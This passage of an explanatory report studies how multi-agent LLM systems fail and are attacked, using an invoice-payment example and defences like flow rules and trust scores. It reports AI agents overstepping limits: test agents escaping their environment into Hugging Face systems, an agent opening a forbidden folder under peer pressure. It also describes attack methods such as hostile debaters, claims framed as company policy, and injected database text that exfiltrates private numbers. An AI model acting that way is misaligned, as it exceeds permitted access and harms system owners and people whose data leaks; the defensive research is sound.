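In a third case, all five checkers are honest, but they look up the supplier's bank account in the case file, where a compromised mail reader has recorded the attacker's account. If they all rely on the file, the majority is always wrong. If each relies on it only half the time, each is right 40% of the time and the majority is right 31.7% of the time, so the vote is less accurate than a single checker.

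The vote count alone doesn't show whether the checkers' errors are independent or come from a shared source. If the errors are independent, all five checkers would be wrong together on one invoice in 3,125, so a unanimous verdict would be strong evidence. But if all five believe the same source, their approvals are no stronger evidence than a single approval. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about agents that repeat and endorse each other's claims.

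### Persuasion in debate

Debate makes agents less independent in the hope that good arguments will win, and with honest agents they sometimes do. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), a study of causal reasoning, debate between two models that initially disagreed corrected far more answers than it spoiled. *SLMJury* (2026) found a less favourable result with three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B. When the copies disagreed, the correct one switched to the others' answer in 35 to 40% of cases, and debate slightly lowered overall accuracy, from 87.8% to 87.0%.

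*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of a hostile debater. Three agents discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and one had instructions to defend a wrong answer throughout. The accuracy of the final vote generally fell by 10% to almost 40% compared with debates among honest agents.

Part of that loss comes from the hostile agent's own vote. The change between the first and last rounds is a better measure of persuasion because the hostile agent votes in both. With GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points over the debate, depending on the set of questions, while agreement with the hostile agent rose by 28 to 40 points. GPT-4o resisted much better. Its accuracy changed by between −6 and +9 points, and its agreement with the hostile agent fell. Adding agents or rounds gave little protection.

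These models are old, but persuasion remains a problem in more recent work. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) examined groups whose members each saw only part of the evidence. One assigned deceiver reduced the other members' votes for the truth by 50.6 percentage points. Members of such a group depend on each other for facts, so they may be unable to check a false report even if they reason well.

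### One agent that never changes its mind

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this kind of influence with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to study how people in a group revise their opinions. In each round, agent *i* updates its belief as follows:

*bᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *γᵢsᵢ* + (1 − *γᵢ*)[*αᵢbᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *αᵢ*) Σⱼ *wᵢⱼbⱼ*(*t*)]

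Here *bᵢ*(*t*) is the agent's belief in round *t*, for example the probability it gives to an invoice being genuine, and *sᵢ* is its initial belief, before the discussion. Its stubbornness *γᵢ* is the weight it gives to its initial belief. It gives a share *αᵢ* of the remaining weight to its current belief and divides the rest among its peers, with each peer *j* receiving a fraction *wᵢⱼ*. These fractions add up to 1.

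For example, a checker with *γ* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.5 might start by giving the invoice a 10% chance of being genuine. If its peers' beliefs average 90%, its next belief is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.42, or 42%.

A hostile agent can sway a group by repeating its claim. If the honest agents have no attachment to their first beliefs (*γ* = 0), they all end up adopting the claim, because each round moves their beliefs closer to the attacker's fixed position. The attacker needs no special competence or reputation, as long as the others give it some weight.

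If the honest agents are somewhat stubborn, the group settles on a mixture of everyone's first beliefs. The attacker's share of that mixture depends on its position and on the effective pull of peers,

*ψ* = (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*) / (1 − *α* + *γα*)

which is two-thirds for the checker above. At the centre of a star of *N* agents, the attacker's share is 1/*N* + *ψ*(*N* − 1)/*N*. In a group of six such agents, that is 72%, compared with 17% if everyone had equal influence. The next table also gives the shares for the other two positions, assuming that honest agents weight their peers equally.

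| Attacker's position among six agents | Share of the final belief (worked example) | Attack success in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 72% | 65% |
| Any position in a mesh | 40% | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 29% | 24% |

The experimental figures come from ten-round debates with six recent models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Abedini and colleagues used questions about common sense and about choosing the right software tool. They counted how often honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one on questions the group answered correctly without an attacker. The two columns measure different things, so only the rankings can be compared. In the invoice system, a compromised coordinator would hold the strongest position and a compromised mail reader the weakest.

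Abedini and colleagues asked the agents to report their beliefs in each round and fitted the equation's parameters afterwards; the agents don't use the equation themselves. The fitted model explained 85 to 98% of the variation in the reported beliefs (*R²* between 0.851 and 0.982). When they fitted it only up to round seven and predicted the last three rounds, *R²* was between 0.766 and 0.968. Beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, which makes the last rounds easier to predict, but the equation is still a good summary of these debates.

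### Three defences and their costs

Under the model, one of three ways to limit a hostile agent's influence is for the company to add honest agents, which requires more computing. Increasing the group from four to eight agents generally reduced attack success, but it could not make up for a hostile agent at the centre of a star. That agent keeps a share of at least *ψ* however many honest agents join.

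Instructions can also make agents harder to sway, for instance by telling them to examine a peer's claim before accepting it. But stubborn agents have more trouble agreeing, and a stubborn agent that is honestly mistaken also gains influence. The smallest model tested, Ministral-3-14B, remained highly vulnerable regardless of its instructions.

The remaining option is to give the attacker less weight, but honest agents don't know who the attacker is. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) notes that a hostile agent can also misreport its confidence, so weighting answers by stated confidence would be unsafe. Abedini and colleagues base the weights on performance instead. The system's owner asks the agents questions with known answers and records each agent's reply before that agent hears from the others. The owner then attaches a trust score to each agent's messages and tells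 the recipients to follow the most trusted agents rather than a simple majority.

They tested three versions. The "warm-up" version sets the scores with ten test questions and then freezes them. The "sparse" version starts with equal scores and updates them on a random 20% of later questions. The combined version starts with the warm-up and then makes the sparse updates. An adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and then starts lying.

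| Attacker and defence | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Ordinary, sparse | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Ordinary, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Adaptive, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Adaptive, combined | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

Both simple versions worked well against the ordinary attacker, except that sparse updates made MiniMax-M2.5 more vulnerable. But frozen scores gave the adaptive attacker far more influence than it had with no defence. The combined version undid most of this damage, yet on three of the five models the adaptive attack still succeeded more often than the ordinary attack did with no defence. The adaptive attacker knew exactly which questions were in the warm-up, which Abedini and colleagues call a worst case.

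An attacker in the invoice system might not need to know, because a compromised checker could keep its trust score high by judging every invoice correctly except the one it was meant to get paid. The defence also has no obvious effect on a hostile centre, because the agents at the edge of a star receive messages only from the centre and, in the model, must give it all their peer weight. The results in the table are averages over all three positions, so they don't show how the defence performed against a hostile centre.

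### True reports and a false conclusion

An attacker may not have to lie. In *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a team of attacking agents selected and arranged true social media posts about six news events, such as the Germanwings crash, to suggest a claim that none of the posts made. Sham accounts published the posts, and five analyst agents then read the feed separately and judged the claim.

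Across 14 models, the analysts accepted the suggested claim in about 70 to 75% of cases on average, often with high confidence. The rate ranged from 42% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 92% for Claude 3 Haiku. Two open-weight models were 3 to 5 points more susceptible when told to reason step by step, perhaps because they found more connections between unrelated facts. Among the proprietary models, however, the more capable ones were generally harder to mislead.

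Hu and colleagues then passed the analysts' conclusions on for a final decision, made either by majority vote or by a judge agent that could also read the original posts. The false belief survived in over 60% of cases, and the judge did only slightly better than the vote. The analysts had not exchanged any messages, so the shared feed was enough to make them agree. The feed played the same role as the poisoned source in the vote calculation, although every item in it would pass a fact check.

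The study used a simulated feed, and some of the target claims were unverified rumours rather than known falsehoods, so the success rates may overstate how often the analysts were wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest tracing which evidence supports each step of a conclusion and treating unusually close agreement between agents as a possible warning sign, but they did not test either idea.

### What the Byzantine condition guarantees

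Computer scientists have long studied how a group can agree when some members are faulty or hostile. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Members that may do anything, including telling different members different things, are called Byzantine after this paper.

A group of three cannot reliably reach agreement if even one member is a traitor. Suppose the coordinator tells one checker to approve an invoice, and the other checker claims to have been told to reject it. The first checker can't tell whether the coordinator gave conflicting orders or the other checker is lying. A fourth member adds another report, so a majority can settle the matter. In general, *n* members can tolerate *m* traitors only if *n* ≥ 3*m* + 1, which means fewer than a third of the members can be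 traitors. Tolerating two traitors therefore takes at least seven members.

If this condition holds and the honest members follow a suitable procedure, they all act on the same value, and if the sender is honest, that value is the one it sent. Lamport and colleagues also assume that messages arrive unaltered, that recipients know who sent them, and that members notice when a message is missing. If members sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, a procedure can achieve both results with any number of traitors.

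Neither guarantee ensures that the value is true. The vote with one hostile checker out of five met the condition, but the group was still wrong 18% of the time. With the poisoned case file, no checker was faulty, but all of them could still agree on the wrong account. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice is clearly bad. That argument does not apply to invoices, because paying a fraudulent one is a mistake however evenly the checkers are divided.

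*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats model errors as accidents and therefore uses 2*f* + 1 agents to tolerate *f* errors, so five agents can tolerate two. That calculation is unsuitable for a group that an attacker might join.

Language models also have trouble following an agreement procedure. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3 agents to settle on a number that one of them had proposed. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another and none were hostile, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. Merely mentioning that hostile agents might be present lowered the rate for the larger model from 75.4% to 59.1%. When hostile agents were present, they mostly prevented agreement instead of steering the group to a bad number.

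Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found similar failures with a small Llama model. With two hostile agents in a group of 17, well within the Byzantine condition, the honest agents agreed in 0 to 80% of runs, depending on how random the model's output was. They always agreed once ordinary software removed the two highest and two lowest proposals in each round. However, each figure comes from only ten runs, and the hostile agents pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. The filter also requires values with a meaningful order, so it would not work for bank account numbers.

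According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Byzantine guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents, because the agents' outputs are random and the number of compromised agents can change. The objection about randomness seems too strong, because ordinary software could run the agreement procedure exactly and ask each model only for its verdict. The guarantees would then cover the exchange of verdicts.

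Changes in the number of faulty members are harder to deal with. If all five checkers are copies of one model, a single attack may raise that number from zero to five. In an open system, members may join or create new agents during a task. Yang and colleagues note that a claim about the fraction of hostile members means little unless the system controls who counts as a member, since one attacker could vote under several identities. Compromised agents may also coordinate through messages that look ordinary, so that their votes appear independent.

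### Requiring consensus for critical decisions

OWASP advises requiring a consensus of several agents for critical decisions. This is sound advice against a single compromised agent if the others have their own evidence, but a team still has to decide how many approvals to require. The figures below assume the same five checkers, each right 80% of the time with independent errors. A hostile checker approves fraudulent invoices and rejects genuine ones.

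| Approvals required | Fraudulent invoice paid, all honest | Fraudulent invoice paid, one hostile | Genuine invoice paid, all honest | Genuine invoice paid, one hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 18.1% | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 73.7% | 41.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 32.8% | 0% |

A stricter rule prevents more fraud but blocks more payments to honest suppliers, and under the strictest rule one hostile checker can stop every payment. The company could send rejected invoices to an employee instead of refusing them, but a hostile checker could then create a lot of work for that employee. If the checkers all believe the same poisoned file, the company will pay the fraudulent invoice under every rule.

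Separate evidence is therefore a better safeguard than more approvals. One checker could compare the account with the company's own records, another could look for proof of delivery, and each could submit a verdict before seeing anyone else's. Agents that score answers need the same precautions. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) combines the scores of several evaluator agents with a form of median, which works as long as most evaluators are honest. If three honest evaluators give an answer 8, 8 and 9 points and two hostile ones give it 0, the average falls to 5 but the median stays at 8. However, if the honest evaluators have all been misled by the poisoned file, the median will be wrong too.

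## How errors spread and grow across agent chains

A false entry in the case file misleads the agents that rely on it even if nobody planted it. Suppose the mail reader opens a badly scanned invoice for €1,400 and can't tell whether the first digit is a 1 or a 7. It reports "€7,400, first digit unclear". The coordinator shortens this to "€7,400" and records it in the case file. The policy checker finds the amount within the supplier's spending limit and approves it, and the payment agent pays €6,000 too much. A month later, the policy checker compares the next invoice with this one and treats €7,400 as normal.

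The summary removed the only hint that someone should look at the scan again. After that, the number looked more reliable at every stage, because it had an approval, then a payment, then a place in the company's history. OWASP calls false information that spreads this way a cascading hallucination. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite unrelated to the threat-modelling method of the same name, found that runs with wrong results often finish without an error message.

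### Ten steps at 95% accuracy

Consider a job with ten steps, each of which is right 95% of the time if its input is right. If a single mistake spoils the result, the whole chain is right with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 59.9%

Now add a checker that examines every step and catches and corrects half the errors. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chain is right with probability

0.975¹⁰ ≈ 77.6%

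The checker reduces the failure rate from about 40% to 22%. It would have to catch about 90% of errors to make the whole chain as reliable as a single step.

If each of *n* steps has an error rate *p* and a checker catches a share *d* of the errors, the probability of a correct result is [1 − *p*(1 − *d*)]ⁿ. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses the same quantities for a team whose members work on separate subtasks while a central agent checks their work. It assumes that the members' errors are independent, that any uncaught error makes the result wrong, and that the checker's detection rate is constant.

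Correlated errors can make a chain more or less accurate. If the same 5% of invoices, such as the bad scans, cause the errors at every step, the chain gets the other 95% right. But if the checker is a copy of the model it checks and misreads the same digits, it may catch nothing, and accuracy drops back to 59.9%.

### Where real systems go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares below, which come from an early version of the 2025 study. They may differ in the later version, which covers more than 1,600 runs.

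| Category | Share of failures | How it could look in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8% | Nobody told the agents what to do with an unclear amount |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | The coordinator leaves the mail reader's doubt out of its summary |
| Task verification | 21.3% | The policy checker compares the amount with the limit but not with the order |

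*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a verification failure in a forecasting task. Agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the evidence they received had any substance.

How agents respond to an initial mistake may matter more than the mistake itself. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed runs in fields including medicine, programming and finance. Problems with correcting errors and reaching decisions were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Because the study included only failed runs, it can't show how often discussion fixes mistakes.

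### How topology changes the damage

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. In some trials, they rewrote the agent's role so that it would make errors the other agents were unlikely to notice. In others, software inserted errors directly into the agent's messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts.

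Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents discuss the work as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent sees several versions of an answer. The ranking is more reliable than the figures, because the paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems (12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods). Also, one linear system and one flat system did only programming, the task where performance fell most.

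Obvious errors sometimes did little harm or even improved the result, because another agent asked for a correction and the faulty agent then fixed older mistakes too. But all six systems could accept faulty code if it contained a comment falsely claiming that the bug had been fixed.

Huang and colleagues then told agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector that reviewed every message. The faulty agent had lowered one linear system's programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. The two measures together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss. That is much better than catching half the errors, but software can test whether code works, and a wrong account number is harder to detect because it looks just like a right one.

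Newer models will not necessarily limit the spread of errors better. The 2026 position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports that large models reached near-total consensus with almost no error correction, while small models stayed more independent. By contrast, in the debate experiments in the previous section, GPT-4 resisted a hostile debater much better than GPT-3.5 did.

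### What "17 times more errors" means

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. These multipliers are not failure rates. The researchers compared 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, with equal computing budgets. The third column below is calculated from the paper's average success rates.

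| Arrangement | Average success | Failure rate relative to one agent | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Debate among equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator plus direct messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

A single agent already failed at 53% of the tasks, so no arrangement of agents could fail twice as often. The large factors are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on text in the execution logs. Kim and colleagues give factors of about 1.1 to 1.3 for final results.

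The independent agents also never exchanged messages. Software joined their outputs, so the figure of 17.2 describes uncorrected mistakes rather than mistakes that spread from agent to agent. Once the analysis accounted for other measures of coordination, the amplification factor had no significant effect on success by itself.

The differences between tasks are more useful for judging chains. In a planning game where each step depended on the previous one, every multi-agent arrangement did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70%. In financial analysis, which agents could divide into parallel parts, every arrangement did better, by 57 to 81%. Agents left out necessary context less often with an orchestrator (8.3% of cases) than when working independently (24.1%).

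### Planting one false fact

Under Yang and colleagues' criterion, lower scores like these are security failures only if they break a rule the system's owner has set. Overpaying because of a smudged digit is a costly mistake. If the company forbids payments above the purchase order amount, it is also a security failure, even though nobody intended it.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by supplying the first error. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed single false claims through six frameworks and described their spread with this equation:

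*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*))[1 − Πⱼ(1 − *βsⱼ*(*t*))]

Here *sᵢ*(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. An agent that relies on the claim drops it with probability *δ*. An agent that doesn't rely on it can adopt it from any agent *j* whose messages it reads, and *β* is the chance that one such message persuades it. The product is the probability that none of the messages persuade it.

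At first, the claim spreads if *βρ* > *δ*, where *ρ* is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whose messages. In a mesh of five agents, each reads four others, so *ρ* = 4. With the values that Xie and colleagues fitted to their mesh, *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025, *βρ* is 1.48, almost 60 times *δ*. No fitted value of *δ* exceeded 0.025, so agents rarely dropped a claim after adopting it. The threshold is not useful for a one-way chain, where *ρ* is zero but an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

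Xie and colleagues imitated an accidental error by putting an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in some systems with a reviewer. But agents are supposed to trust their standing instructions, so the test doesn't show how often a model's own mistake would spread this far.

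In the attack experiments, the false claim arrived as an ordinary message and spread much more often when its wording made it sound authoritative. A bare statement reached the final result in at most 12% of runs in all but one setting. When the attacker presented the claim as company policy, the rate was 85 to 100% in five frameworks and 32 to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. Presenting it as an urgent security fix worked almost as well.

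How far an error spread also depended on where it began. In two star-shaped systems, an error that began with the central agent reached every agent, but when it began with a worker, the infection rates were only 9.7% and 15.9%. The mail reader in the invoice system is a worker, but the coordinator can't pay any invoice without its reports, so an attacker could still use it to get a false account number to the coordinator.

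Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. Their evidence is weak, because they measured how much faulty work had built up before a correction, an amount that would grow with any delay.

Their defence splits each message into individual claims, records where each came from, and compares it with confirmed claims. It sends any claim that contradicts them back to the agent that wrote it. Depending on the setting, it either checks new claims or forwards them marked as unverified. That mark would have preserved the doubt about the smudged digit.

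| Method | Runs with an uninfected result | Usable and uninfected results | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim tracking, least checking | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracking, most checking | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads or writes, so the number used indicates the cost. Some results were worse than the averages, such as a rate of 58% for the cheapest setting in LangGraph when the claim was presented as company policy. Blocking was essential, because when the system identified bad claims but didn't stop them, only 3% of results were uninfected, about the same as with no defence. The checks relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves, and a company would need equally good records of its own.

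### Breaking a rule because others do

Agents can also pick up a willingness to break rules from one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Laurmaa, an engineer at the security company Check Point, reports in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* that hundreds of these agents coordinated their escape from the test environment on an improvised message board. The first agent turned to the others after concluding that it could not solve its task alone.

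OpenAI later released some of the messages, and Laurmaa quotes one in which the agent acknowledged that the action was outside its permitted scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

This is evidence that the agent used its peers' behaviour to justify its own, but it doesn't prove that the agent would have stopped without them. To measure the peers' influence, investigators would have to compare these runs with runs in which the agents could not communicate.

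Laurmaa, an engineer at the security company Check Point, describes an experiment that tested peer influence more directly. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. It was supposed to report the problem and ask for help instead. Before each step, it saw a message board where ten teammates posted updates. The researchers had scripted all the teammates' messages, so only the tested agent was real. They repeated each condition hundreds of times.

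| Teammates' behaviour | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| *First series:* no pressure | 33% |
| Insist that the restriction no longer applies | 11% |
| Argue that the benefits outweigh the cost | 9% |
| Ask the agent to return a favour | 17% |
| One teammate agrees to the rule, then breaks it | 48% |
| *Main series:* no reversals | 44% |
| Four teammates reverse | 74% |
| Eight teammates reverse | 98% |

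The agent became more likely to follow the rule when a teammate argued for breaking it from the start, but more likely to break it when a teammate switched to that position. Laurmaa suggests that a teammate that switches appears to have learned something new, while one that argues for a violation from the start is easier to recognise as a source of pressure.

The agent's explanations are consistent with this. In more than 400 violations after a reversal, it never mentioned a teammate. About 90% of the time it gave no reason, and otherwise it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. The reversals may have made that message more believable, in which case the rule-breaking was partly another cascade from a false claim.

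The experiment shows how scripted peers influence one agent, but not whether a violation would spread through a team. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule influenced the agent as much as the scripted ones did, which makes such spread plausible. Check Point adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, and an agent with a firmer initial tendency might be harder to sway. Laurmaa does not name the model, and Check Point sells a product for controlling agents, so an independent replication would be valuable.

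An attacker who can post to a shared board could imitate such reversals without asking any agent to do anything, so a filter for malicious instructions would have little to detect. Laurmaa recommends enforcing access rules outside the model and investigating when several agents abandon the same restriction within a short time. In the experiment, ordinary file permissions would have kept the folder closed no matter how many agents abandoned the restriction. Investigators also need a record of the messages each agent read before it acted, because the agent's own log may omit the ones that influenced it.

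## Information leaks between agents with different privileges

The messages and logs that investigators need after an incident can contain confidential data. Suppose a supplier e-mails the invoice company to ask when it will pay invoice 118. The coordinator asks the payment agent, which replies with the company's bank account number, the account's balance of €3,900, and the date the next customer payment is expected, the 30th. The coordinator forwards the whole reply to the mail reader, which tells the supplier to expect payment on the 30th.

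The mail reader now has the bank details in its context, and copies may remain in the case file and the message log. An auditor who reads only outgoing mail would miss this. The next invoice with planted instructions could make the mail reader send the bank details to a stranger. Yang and colleagues therefore count any flow of protected information to an unauthorised principal as a breach of confidentiality, even if the final answer looks safe.

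### The flow rule

An information-flow rule follows data through the system instead of inspecting only the result. Each item *x* has a label *R*(*x*), the set of principals that may read it. If an agent produces an output *y* from several items, the output carries the restrictions of every item that shaped it:

*R*(*y*) = *R*(*x₁*) ∩ *R*(*x₂*) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*xₙ*)

Software delivers *y* only to principals in *R*(*y*).

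In the invoice system, all four agents may read the supplier's question, and all except the mail reader may read the bank details. The payment agent's answer drew on both, so the coordinator may read it but may not forward it to the mail reader, either in full or as a summary. If the payment agent records the balance in the case file and the software treats the file as a single item, the mail reader loses access to the whole file unless the company labels each entry separately.

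Applied strictly, the rule also blocks the harmless reply, because the balance determined the payment date. Practical systems therefore need exceptions, known as declassification, that let a person or a fixed rule release a limited piece of restricted data. The company could allow only a payment date to pass to the mail reader.

### What a check of the final answer misses

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much sensitive data goes unseen in this way, using 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and company administration. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, of which the task required three. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ran each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

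| Where an unneeded sensitive field appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of these places, two agents | 68.9% |

Adding a second agent reduced leaks in the final answer but increased the total exposure. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, an internal channel leaked but the final answer did not. This figure is a share of all runs, although El Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as the share of violations that an output check misses. An output check would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked.

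The agents mostly overshared by default, since messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and in 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks. The leak rate depends on the set-up. A smaller test of four frameworks without attacks found leaks in 28 to 35% of runs. In another sample, agents passed unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62 to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such data appeared in tool arguments in 74% of scenarios and in logs in 85%.

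These figures measure oversharing rather than breaches. A medical history in a message to a scheduling agent counts as a leak even if nobody outside the clinic sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues justify this definition by citing data-protection laws that require organisations to limit internal sharing, and the damage a later compromise could do.

### Leaks without an attacker

Withholding information is harder when the task depends on that information. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) created 200 negotiations, over matters such as research funding or a power line, with three to seven agents in each. Every agent had some facts it could share and some it should keep private. No agent had instructions to extract secrets, but real bargaining may include hostile counterparts that do.

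In one condition, the agents had to work out for themselves which facts were sensitive. In the other, their instructions listed the private facts and the penalties for revealing them. GPT-5 then read each transcript and judged whether it could infer each private fact.

| Model | Leaked without a list | Leaked with a list | Fully disclosed with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
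| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

The paper's abstract wrongly gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate with explicit instructions. Most of the leaks were hints. For example, an agent whose secret was a personal financial interest remarked that a project would help its career.

Keeping information private seems to have made negotiations less successful. With the list, the share that ended in agreement fell from 13.5% to 9.2% for GPT-4 and from 7.9% to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreements were rare even without the list, and two of the models never reached one. Proposals also tended to satisfy more of the task's constraints when agents had leaked more private information.

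Some of those disclosures may have been reasonable. *PiSAs* (2026), a later privacy benchmark, points out that MAGPIE attaches a penalty to each private fact instead of judging who may receive it. MAGPIE therefore shows how well agents keep secrets, but not whether they follow a flow rule that lets a fact go to one agent but not another.

### Distance from the secret

The communication graph also affects how far private data travels. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, gave one agent a document with invented personal data and had a second agent try to obtain it by presenting its questions as necessary for the shared task. Groups of four to six agents talked for up to ten rounds, and the researchers counted how many of the 104 private items appeared in the second agent's final message or could be inferred from it.

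With six agents running Llama-3.1-70B, the curious agent recovered 25.3% of the items in a mesh, 23.2% in a star and 13.0% in a chain. Distance between agents explains much of the difference. In the chain, the rate was 21.8% for direct neighbours and fell with each further hop, to 13.5%, 6.4%, 3.5% and 1.3%. Most leaks happened in the first two or three rounds.

The results for the star apply most directly to the invoice system. An agent at the edge recovered 30.8% of the items when the central agent held the secret, and 12.8% when another edge agent held it. Bank details are therefore safer with the payment agent than with the coordinator, as long as the payment agent does not write them into the case file.

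Model choice mattered more than topology. GPT-4o leaked at most about 5% in any topology. The ranking of the topologies was less stable for models that leaked little. For example, with four agents running GPT-4o mini, a ring leaked more than a mesh. Across the tests, dates and places leaked most often, names leaked rarely, and national identity and card numbers almost never leaked.

### An access check in the wrong place

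Database permissions did not prevent such leaks in a system tested in *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026). An orchestrator directed a database agent and an agent that sent e-mails. The database had a public table of employees and a private one with their Social Security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only when the user had permission.

The attacker had no permission to read the private numbers but could write to the public table, and planted text there. When an authorised employee later asked an ordinary question, the database agent read the planted text, fetched the private numbers and told the orchestrator that they had to be sent to a certain address. The orchestrator passed this on to the e-mail agent. The employee's permissions allowed every database query.

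Naik and colleagues ran ten versions of the attack with five ordinary questions and three database sizes. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct data reached the attacker's address. The table shows the average number of questions per successful attack, with ranges across the three database sizes.

| Model behind all agents | Attacker knows the table layout | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
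| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, no success in the others | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

A strong orchestrator did not make up for weaker models in the other roles. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the other agents, the attack succeeded about once every 6 to 16 questions. The database agent paraphrased the planted instruction, so it no longer looked suspicious when it reached the orchestrator. With the two models swapped, the attack failed completely in most settings and needed at least 84 questions in the rest.

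In the study's comparison with a single agent, adding an orchestrator made leaks more frequent for some models but not all. The attacker's goal in this test was to have the private numbers copied into the public table, which requires no e-mail agent. GPT-4.1 mini leaked once in 12 to 42 questions as a lone database agent and once in 8 to 13 with an orchestrator in front of it. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked alone but leaked once in 78 to 500 questions with an orchestrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly less often with the orchestrator.

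The permission check covered only the identity of the requester. A flow rule would also have checked the destination. Under that rule, the private numbers would carry a label that excludes outside addresses, so the e-mail software would have blocked them from being sent there regardless of what the agents had concluded.

### Three permitted facts and one secret price

Data can also leak through facts that every agent had permission to release. Suppose the invoice company buys metal brackets, and one of its suppliers wants to know what a competitor charges. The supplier asks three questions on different days. Three agents each approve one answer, and the mail reader sends them:

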